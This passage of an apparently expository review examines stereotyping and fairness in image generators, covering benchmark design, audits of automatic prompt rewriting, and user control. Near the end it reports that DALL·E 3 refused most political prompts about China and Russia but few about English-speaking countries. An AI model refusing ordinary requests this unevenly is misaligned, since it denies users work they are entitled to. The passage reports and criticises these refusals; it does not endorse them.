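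The image generators hardly distinguished the two kinds of prompt. DALL·E 3's portraits showed the gender with the relevant extreme value 58.4% of the time when that was the correct answer and 55.8% of the time when gender was supposed to make no difference. For race, the figures were 30.3% and 27.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that image generators lack knowledge of the world, but the four they tested are now old. A newer system that reasons about a prompt before drawing would probably distinguish the prompts better, as the language model in DivBench did with popes and chief executives.

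*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) treats this ability as a separate part of fairness. It distinguishes descriptive tests, which concern facts, from normative tests, which concern values, and from tests that only measure association. Across 16,000 questions and ten models, it found that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire when a model needs to recognise a difference between groups. Training a model to ignore all group differences will make its answers about life expectancy worse, even though it will improve its answers about shoplifters.

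### Prompts that could be either

Fact-or-Fair's subjective prompts are not always worded clearly enough to tell them apart from objective ones. "Most likely to engage in shoplifting" is literally a request to compare probabilities. If race and gender were all that anyone knew about a person, the group with the highest rate would be the statistically correct answer. Huang and colleagues want an even mixture because a guard who judged shoppers by group rates would treat innocent people unjustly. That is a good moral reason, but the question about likelihood still has an answer.

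Another subjective prompt asks for a person in a clinic who is least at risk of severe illness or death from COVID-19. It isn't clear from the prompt who wrote it. A public health office might use the portrait in a leaflet about who should get a vaccine first, and would want it to be medically accurate. A hospital might hang the same portrait in a waiting room, where an even mixture would do no harm.

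The limit applies again in such cases, because one set of portraits has to serve both users. A developer can choose a compromise, such as 70% accuracy with the errors spread evenly. The proof gives the highest entropy possible at each level of accuracy, but it doesn't show which level to choose. Asking the user would avoid the compromise if the user has thought about what they want.

### Whether a portrait can represent a rate

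More fundamentally, the objective image prompts are ambiguous. A poverty rate describes a group, so it isn't obvious what a portrait of one person "representing" the highest poverty rate should show. Fact-or-Fair accepts only a portrait of someone from the group with the highest rate, but most people would probably expect a portrait of a poor person.

The group with the highest poverty rate may not include most of the poor. In an invented town, 800 residents belong to group A and 200 to group B, and the poverty rate is 10% in A and 20% in B. Group B has the higher rate, but 80 of the town's 120 poor residents belong to A. A generator that drew the poor in their real proportions would score only 33% for factuality, because a third of them belong to B.

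To get full marks, an image model would have to show someone from group B in every portrait of poverty. Every picture would then represent poverty with the same narrow set of features, which is hard to distinguish from a stereotype. The test is sound for a language model, which can name the group in a sentence without implying that all its members are poor. A chart of poverty rates would be the best picture of the same fact, but FairFace could not score it because it contains no face.

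Chance-level accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the generators hadn't learned the statistics, because they may instead have responded reasonably to an odd request.

Accuracy usually conflicts less with evenness if it means matching real proportions, as with the population target in the example of doctors in Lahore. A perfectly accurate set has the same entropy as the population, which is 0.88 if 30% of the doctors are women and 0.29 if 5% are. If half are women, accuracy and evenness require the same proportions. The strict limit, under which perfect accuracy leaves no variety, comes from giving each prompt a single correct group.

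### American figures and four racial groups

The prompt for language models specified America, but the image prompt named no country, so nothing in it indicated that the images would be scored against US figures. The countries with the highest obesity rates are Pacific islands such as Tonga. Fact-or-Fair counts Pacific Islanders as Asian, and Asians have the lowest obesity rate in the US figures, so a portrait of a Tongan for "the highest obesity rate" would be scored as wrong. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) instead compares generated faces with global population statistics, a more natural choice when the prompt names no place. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics may not generalize beyond American society.

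The list of groups affects even the answers about the United States. Native Americans have a lower life expectancy than any of the four groups, but they are not an answer option, so the test marks a different group as correct. The list also omits categories such as "multiple races".

The entropy score also depends on which groups are listed. Bochernitsan and colleagues use Asian, Black, Indian and White, with no Hispanic category. Fact-or-Fair uses four groups that include Hispanic, and a set of portraits split equally among them has an entropy of 1. If Bochernitsan and colleagues' classifier labelled all the Hispanic faces White, the same portraits would score 0.75. The inequality holds for any list of groups, but the number it gives varies with the list.

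### Streets and houses

Most of the disputes in Pakistan, Uganda and Switzerland were about features of places, where the choice of list is a much bigger problem. Suppose half the pictures of homes in Kampala show huts and half show villas. The entropy is 1 if the list has two types of home, 0.5 if it has four, and a third if it has eight. A developer could therefore raise or lower the score by changing the list, without changing any of the pictures.

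Showing equal numbers of women and men has some moral appeal because women and men have equal standing, but that reason does not apply to villas and rented rooms. In the invented Kampala survey, where the shares of the four types of home were 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a perfectly realistic set of images would have an entropy of 0.82. Raising that to 1 would mean showing villas five times as often as they occur. For a single landmark such as the Lotus Tower, variety would be an error.

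Many features can appear together rather than as alternatives. One picture of a street in Lahore can show electricity poles, stray cats and a new office building. A researcher could treat each feature as a separate yes-or-no question with k = 2, but perfectly even representation would then require poles in exactly half the pictures, which neither PK-4 nor an ambassador asked for.

A simpler limit does carry over. If two features can't appear in the same picture, their shares can't add up to more than 100%. Suppose residents want at least 80% of street pictures to show poles and a tourist board wants at least 60% to show none. No generator can satisfy both with one set of pictures, because the shares add up to 140%. This argument requires agreement about what counts as a pole, but it doesn't require a list of groups or the use of entropy.

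As with images of people, more specific prompts can avoid the conflict. The tourist board can ask for a street suitable for a poster, a resident can ask for an ordinary street, and the same generator can give each the right picture. If both type only "a street in Lahore", whoever sets the default has to decide how often the poles appear.

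## Automatic prompt rewriting: stereotypes added, stereotypes removed, and the user's control

When someone types "a street in Lahore" into a commercial image generator, a language model often rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. This step, called prompt revision, expands a few words into a paragraph describing the light, buildings and clothing. Developers use it because detailed descriptions tend to give better pictures. The rewrite also fills in many details the user left open, possibly including electricity poles.

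In September 2026, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues published *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, an audit of automatic prompt rewriting in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. They point out that users typically can't disable the rewriting and often don't know it happens. Earlier studies of cultural bias looked only at the finished images, so they couldn't show whether a pyramid in the background came from the image model or from words a language model had added to the prompt.

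### 280 scenes in 31 settings

Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote 280 short English prompts, such as "a living room" and "a family", on 14 subjects from housing to policing. They first submitted each prompt without naming a place, as a baseline. They then translated it into a local language and added the place, so one version asked, in Italian, for a living room in Italy. They used 15 languages in 31 pairings of language and place. Switzerland, for example, appears in German, French and Italian. The full set, called WORLDVIEW, has 8,960 prompts, made up of the 280 baseline prompts and 280 for each pairing.

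The team collected DALL·E 3's rewrites in January 2025, Imagen 4's in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5's in April 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gave 12 May 2026 as the shutdown date for DALL·E 3, and OpenAI later scheduled GPT-Image-1.5's shutdown for 1 December. The findings therefore describe these models, and testing their replacements would require a new audit.

The first score measures markedness, a term from linguistics. "Female doctor" is marked and "doctor" is not, because speakers treat the second as the normal case. To apply this to places, the researchers turned each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

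markedness = 1 − cos(b, c),

where b is the rewrite of the baseline prompt and c the rewrite of the same prompt with a place. The score is 0 if the two have the same direction, and the researchers averaged it over all the prompts for a place.

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35) and Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, up to 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were nearly as high. When a user names no country, the rewriters therefore describe something closer to the United States than to any other place in the set.

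A high score is not necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland should differ from one with no stated location. Part of the gap may also come from language, because the American prompts were in English, like the baseline, and the Finnish ones were not. GPT-Image also returned 52.6% of its rewrites in other languages, and the researchers translated those back with software. Germany's low score suggests that language doesn't explain the whole gap.

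### Chalets, pyramids and a koala

The second score measures flattening, which means reducing a culture to a few features that appear whatever the subject of the image. The researchers listed the words that each rewriter had added and gave each word a TF-IDF score. This standard measure is high for words that are common in the rewrites for one place and rare in the rest. They then calculated

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2.

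Prevalence is the share of the different words added for a place that are distinctive, meaning they score above the 75th percentile for that system. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every language and system. Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image with Swedish prompts. In these Swiss and Nordic settings, only 15% to 22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but 77% to 96% of the prompts contained at least one of the top ten words. "Alps" or "alpine" came first on all nine Swiss lists, usually followed closely by "chalet" and "snow". "Pyramid" came first for Egypt in all three systems. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

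Some of the rewrites add comically stereotyped details. DALL·E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree to a request for an opposition politician in Australia. A request for a person doing sports in Egypt became one for a person running along the Nile with pyramids in the background. GPT-Image put a Finnish lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings with a hint of the national flag.

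Urman and colleagues decided which words were stereotypical by reading the lists themselves, without asking residents. The Swiss evaluators who rated Gemini's pictures would probably agree with them about chalets, but other words are harder to judge. Imagen's list for Egypt includes koshary, a cheap and very common dish that someone from Cairo might welcome in a picture of lunch. The list doesn't show whether the rewriter added koshary to scenes of meals or to scenes unrelated to food, such as a courtroom.

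DALL·E 3's rewriter also seems to have followed a diversity instruction. It expanded the prompt "a family" to specify an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. The most distinctive words in its prompts about China included the names of six ethnic groups, among them Han, Uighur, Hui and Zhuang. The rewriter was apparently adding variety to correct one bias while also adding stereotypes such as pyramids and koalas.

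### What the flattening score rewards

Urman and colleagues write that they used the arithmetic mean of prevalence and spread, and not the geometric mean, in order to penalise places where one is high and the other low. The arithmetic mean doesn't do this. Take a place with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90, which is typical of Switzerland:

arithmetic mean = (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54

geometric mean = √(0.18 × 0.90) ≈ 0.40.

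Unlike the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean does not penalise the imbalance, because a place with 0.54 on both parts would also have an arithmetic mean of 0.54.

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean can change the ranking. A hypothetical place with a prevalence of 0.35 and a spread of 0.50 has an arithmetic mean of about 0.43, well below that of the Swiss example, but a geometric mean of about 0.42, slightly above it. The researchers found that the ranking was fairly stable when they varied the 75th percentile and the number of top words, but all of those tests used the arithmetic mean.

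Penalising imbalance might have been a mistake anyway. A rewriter that had sixty specific details about Romania and added each only where it belonged would have high prevalence and low spread, and nobody would call that flattening. A rewriter that had only snow and chalets to add, and put them everywhere, would have the opposite scores. Spread alone better matches the Swiss and Ugandan evaluators' complaints, and Switzerland still does badly by that measure.

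Spread has a weakness too, because a prompt counts if it contains any one of ten words. If each word appeared independently in 15% of the prompts, about 80% would contain at least one (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Some of the Swiss rewrites may therefore have gained only a lake or a meadow, so the Swiss figures don't show that nearly every rewrite had a chalet.

### The same image model with and without rewriting

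In the commercial systems, on average, between 33% and 46% of the most distinctive features of a place's pictures were already among the most distinctive words in its rewritten prompts. This overlap doesn't prove that the rewriting put stereotypes in the pictures. The image model might have drawn them anyway, and the overlap could arise because the rewriting model and the image model were trained on similar data.

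To separate the two steps, the researchers used two image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewrites of them, then had a vision-language model describe every picture. SDXL and Flux have their own biases, but these are present in both conditions, so a consistent difference between the two sets of pictures must come from the rewriting.

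The clearest effect was on pictures of Britain. With Flux, the share of descriptions that mentioned the Union Jack rose from about 12% to 40%, and the share that mentioned double-decker buses rose from 5.5% to 16%. Deserts appeared in 14% of the pictures of Australia, up from none. For each image model, at least 13 words became significantly more common after rewriting and no more than two became rarer. This count overstates the number of stereotypes, since "union" and "jack" refer to one flag, and "sunset", "sunrise" and "horizon" reflect a slight idealisation that has little to do with any culture.

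The flattening score for Britain rose by 34% with SDXL and 52% with Flux, but the scores for the United States and India rose by less than 7%. The published values for this experiment go as high as 1.29, but an average of two shares can't exceed 1, so they are probably sums that weren't divided by two. If so, the percentage changes would still be right, but the values can't be compared with the scores for the commercial systems.

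Markedness also rose, and the rise was significant for all four countries with Flux and for all but India with SDXL. With Flux, the United States had the largest typical rise, although flattening hardly changed there. Markedness probably increases whenever a rewriter adds detail, so the word counts are better evidence of stereotyping.

India shows most clearly how a rewriter can exchange one stereotype for another. Both image models already drew recognisably Indian features from the original prompts, and Flux's included bindis, dhotis and curry. Unpaved ground appeared in 6.7% of the descriptions of SDXL's images before rewriting and in none afterwards, and bare feet were no longer a distinctive feature. Marigolds became distinctive in both models' pictures, and the Taj Mahal in Flux's. The researchers treat the unpaved ground as a generic detail, but it is also the kind of detail that made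 the South Asian focus groups complain about poverty. The rewriting replaced it with something closer to tourist imagery.

The experiment covered only four English-speaking settings (the United States, Britain, Australia and India) because the language of a prompt can change the picture by itself. This excluded Egypt, Finland and most of the other places with the worst word lists. The experiment also used rewrites from only one small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, and GPT-Image's own image model might respond to them differently from SDXL or Flux.

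In a smaller check on Switzerland, the researchers compared pictures from English prompts before and after rewriting. The rewrites added fondue and lederhosen. A Swiss evaluator had already marked Gemini's pictures down for lederhosen. This suggests that the effect also occurs outside English-speaking countries, though the check adds only one country.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), a study of demographic bias, supports the general finding. It examines image generators built around a language model, which come with standing instructions for interpreting and expanding users' prompts. When the researchers removed those instructions, neutral prompts carried weaker gender associations into the image model. A developer who retrains the image model but leaves the instructions unchanged may therefore be fixing the wrong part.

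### Rewriting to remove stereotypes

Prompt rewriting can also be used to reduce stereotypes. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues started with 100 short prompts. Of these, 34 named a nationality ("a Bangladeshi person"), 33 an occupation and 33 an adjective such as "rude" or "beautiful". DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core each made four pictures per prompt, 1,200 in all.

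OpenAI's GPT-4o then answered between nine and twelve yes/no questions about the pictures. Each question asked whether they reinforced a negative stereotype about one thing, such as clothing, age or skin tone. The Social Stereotype Index is the share of yes answers:

SSI = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N,

where x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three yes answers out of twelve give 0.25. GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts to avoid stereotypes while keeping the original request, and the same generators made new pictures.

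| Type of prompt | SSI, original | SSI, rewritten | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupation | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjective | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

The reductions are large, but GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and evaluated the results. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with about 88% of its answers. However, 86% of its answers about the rewritten nationality prompts were "no", so answering "no" every time might have produced nearly as much agreement.

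Rewriting also changed the surroundings more than the people. "A musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, but at a public concert instead of alone in a studio. Dietitians were still all women, and furious people were still all men. For "a CEO", the rewritten prompt produced a diverse group around a conference table, which is more varied but no longer a picture of a CEO.

The index counts only negative stereotypes. The rewritten prompt for the Bangladeshi asked for a confident, smartly dressed person in a city, "reflecting the diversity and modernity of contemporary Bangladesh". If every Bangladeshi in the pictures were confident and smartly dressed, the index would fall to near zero, but the pictures would show an idealised Bangladesh. The Swiss chalets would also score well, because the stereotype they show isn't negative.

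### Why some people preferred the stereotype

Barve and colleagues interviewed 17 people living in the United States. For several prompts, participants described or sketched what they expected to see, then looked at the pictures without knowing that an AI had made them. Later, each participant compared nine pairs of picture sets, with one set in each pair made from the original prompt and the other from the rewritten prompt. Participants favoured the rewritten version in 47% of the 153 comparisons and the original in 43%, and were undecided in 10%.

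The count was 72 to 66, with 15 undecided. A gap of six or more would be quite common if people had chosen by tossing a coin, so the result doesn't show that users prefer pictures either with or without stereotypes.

The interviews explain why so many chose the originals. Participants often judged a picture by whether they could recognise the subject quickly, and stereotyped details made that easy. One expected a French person to stand in a narrow street with balconies and perhaps the Eiffel Tower. Another, thinking of a roommate who studied physics, imagined a scientist with huge glasses and messy hair. Participants also favoured pictures that looked better or felt more relatable, even when they were less accurate.

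Preferences could change during the interview. One participant thought that the first pictures of "a beautiful person", mostly white women, matched expectations, but preferred the set from the rewritten prompt after seeing it. Someone who has seen only one kind of picture may not know that there are alternatives.

Most of the people making these judgements also had no special knowledge of the places shown. One participant, unsure what Bangladeshis looked like, thought of Indian friends instead. When such a viewer finds a picture of a bearded man in traditional clothes fitting, the picture has matched an American expectation, which may itself come from similar pictures. A Bangladeshi might find it fitting for better reasons, or object to it, as PK-11 objected to the beards in Lahore.

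### Cities that could be anywhere

When prompt rewriting removed a stereotype, it often removed signs of the country too. The original pictures of Bangladeshis had markets and rural scenes, while those made from rewritten prompts had city skylines, social events and offices. Barve and colleagues describe the new pictures as more neutral or globally representative, but warn that this can dilute cultural specificity. They give the example of a sushi chef in traditional clothing, a detail that may be accurate and useful to the viewer.

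Their most extreme example is "a felon", for which rewriting the prompt lowered the pictures' score on the index from 0.77 to 0.33. But the new pictures hardly seemed to show a felon any more, and making a picture less about its subject can always make it less stereotyped.

None of the scores described so far would catch this reliably. Suppose a rewriter added "confident colleagues in a bright modern office" to every prompt about every country. Flattening would be very low, because TF-IDF picks out words specific to one place and these would appear for every place. Markedness would also be low, since Dhaka and Denver would both be close to the default. The Social Stereotype Index would register few stereotypes. But the participants in South Asia had asked for pictures that showed more of their own cities, and showing fewer beards and adding an office would not do that.

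### Vague prompts and explicit ones

If the prompt is "a politician" and the rewriter specifies a woman, it doesn't override the user, because the picture has to show somebody. Adding a koala is different because a picture of a politician doesn't need one. If the prompt is "a politician in an empty grey room", adding the Opera House contradicts the user's request. DivBench's context-aware rewriting relied on the same distinction.

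An experiment from December 2023 shows that automatic prompt rewriting can hinder people who know what image they want. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 participants to recreate a given picture as closely as possible, in at least ten attempts. One group used DALL·E 2, another used DALL·E 3 with most of its rewriting suppressed, and a third used DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts without telling them.

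The newer model raised the similarity score by 0.0164 without rewriting but by only 0.0069 with it, so rewriting cancelled 58% of the improvement. GPT-4's rewrites often added unnecessary details or slightly changed participants' meaning. The differences in score are small, and copying a picture is an unusually strict task, but an illustrator or film-maker with a definite scene in mind faces a similar one.

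Image models can contradict a user's prompt even when no rewriter has changed it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts, in which one prompt leaves a detail open, one specifies the stereotype and one specifies its opposite. They chose scenes where the model Qwen-Image already tended towards the stereotype, so the results describe difficult cases, not prompts in general.

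When all three test pictures from the open prompt showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite. The prompt "A woman mover helping with relocation" produced a man in every picture sampled. A strong default therefore restricts even users who state exactly what they want, and weakening it would give them more freedom.

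Newer models follow prompts much better but still default to stereotypes. When Dai and colleagues gave the open prompts to OpenAI's GPT Image 2, 99.6% of its pictures matched the prompt, but it had the highest stereotype score of the four models tested, 3.49 out of 5. Those prompts didn't specify the stereotyped detail, so a model could follow them perfectly and still add the stereotype.

Dai and colleagues also tried rewriting the open prompts for Qwen-Image. A general instruction to make the picture less stereotypical lowered the average stereotype score from 3.39 to 3.01, but the share of pictures that still matched the prompt fell from 87.5% to 76.4%, and the study's combined score got slightly worse. When they told the rewriter which stereotype the prompt was likely to evoke, the stereotype score fell to 2.60 and 80.4% of pictures still matched. But a second automated judge found no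 significant improvement in the combined score, so it is uncertain whether naming the stereotype helps overall.

The result makes sense because a rewriter that has no information about what is wrong with the usual picture of a mover can only add vague professional details, which may displace something the user asked for. Knowing what is wrong with the usual picture of Lahore takes the kind of knowledge the workshop participants had.

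### From a vague idea to a definite one

Some users want a generator to surprise them. *POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for people early in a creative task. The tool makes ten pictures from a prompt and searches for words that describe what they have in common. For example, the prompt "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work" led to words such as "beard" and "apostle". GPT-4o then writes new prompts that vary those shared features, and a filter favours results that differ from the first pictures but stay close to the original request.

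Han and colleagues tested the tool with 28 people, who worked on coffee-machine advertisements, tourist posters, video-game superheroes and flat interiors. Participants rated pictures made with the tool 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than pictures made by the same image model without it. With a version that also learned from their choices, they reached a satisfactory picture in 1.35 fewer rounds than with a comparable version that lacked the added variety. Two of the starting prompts already mentioned a range of users or a variety of visitors, so the tool often gave people what they had asked for.

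More variety could make pictures less realistic or less faithful to the prompt. Participants usually used "realistic" to mean photorealistic. One thought a tourist poster that didn't look like a photograph seemed badly made and would not attract visitors. Others accepted the photographic quality but objected to implausible scenes, such as people using a coffee machine at a picnic. One participant preferred realistic pictures because the illustrated superheroines had exaggerated breasts, so for them realism was also a way to avoid a stereotype.

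Participants also had trouble removing things from images. Someone who told the generator not to use Superman as its example still got heroes who looked like Superman. A user who dislikes what a rewriter adds will naturally try "no snow" or "no pyramids", but it may work better to ask for what should be there instead, such as a street in Helsinki in July.

Many participants began with an open mind and later became more particular, asking for a rainy, cosy café or a specific breed of dog. The same person may therefore welcome a rewriter's ideas at the first prompt but find them annoying by the fifth. One participant did not want novelty even at the start, and chose a conventional male superhero because a wide audience would recognise him. PK-2's warning about restricting the AI artistically applies as much to requiring the AI to correct that choice as to requiring it to include electricity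 poles.

### Showing the rewrite, or turning it off

A developer could leave rewriting on for vague prompts and let users read, edit or refuse the result. Google already offers some of this to developers. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, rewriting is on by default for Imagen 4, but a developer can switch it off with one setting. Google's web console for developers also has a "Help me write" button that lets the user edit a rewritten prompt before making a picture. The audit's statement that users can't disable rewriting is therefore truer for people using finished apps than for the developers who build them.

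Google returns the rewritten text to developers' software only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. Someone who writes a long, careful prompt therefore gets no record of the changes, despite having the most to lose from an unwanted one. xAI, the developer of Grok, stopped returning rewritten prompts around March 2026, so Urman and colleagues had to leave its system out of their audit.

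Google Cloud warns that switching off automatic prompt rewriting may reduce the quality of the images and how well they match the prompt. The images also won't be neutral, because they will still reflect the image model's own defaults, so pictures of India could show fewer marigolds but more unpaved roads.

Refusals take away more of the user's control than rewriting does, and they were just as uneven. DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China and 50% of those about Russia, even after repeated attempts, but fewer than 17% of those about the English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused none of the prompts in the set.

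Showing users the rewritten prompt helps most when they know the place. An Australian who sees the koala there will delete it, and PK-1 could add the stray cats. But someone who has never been to Cairo may read the prompt and leave the pyramids in.
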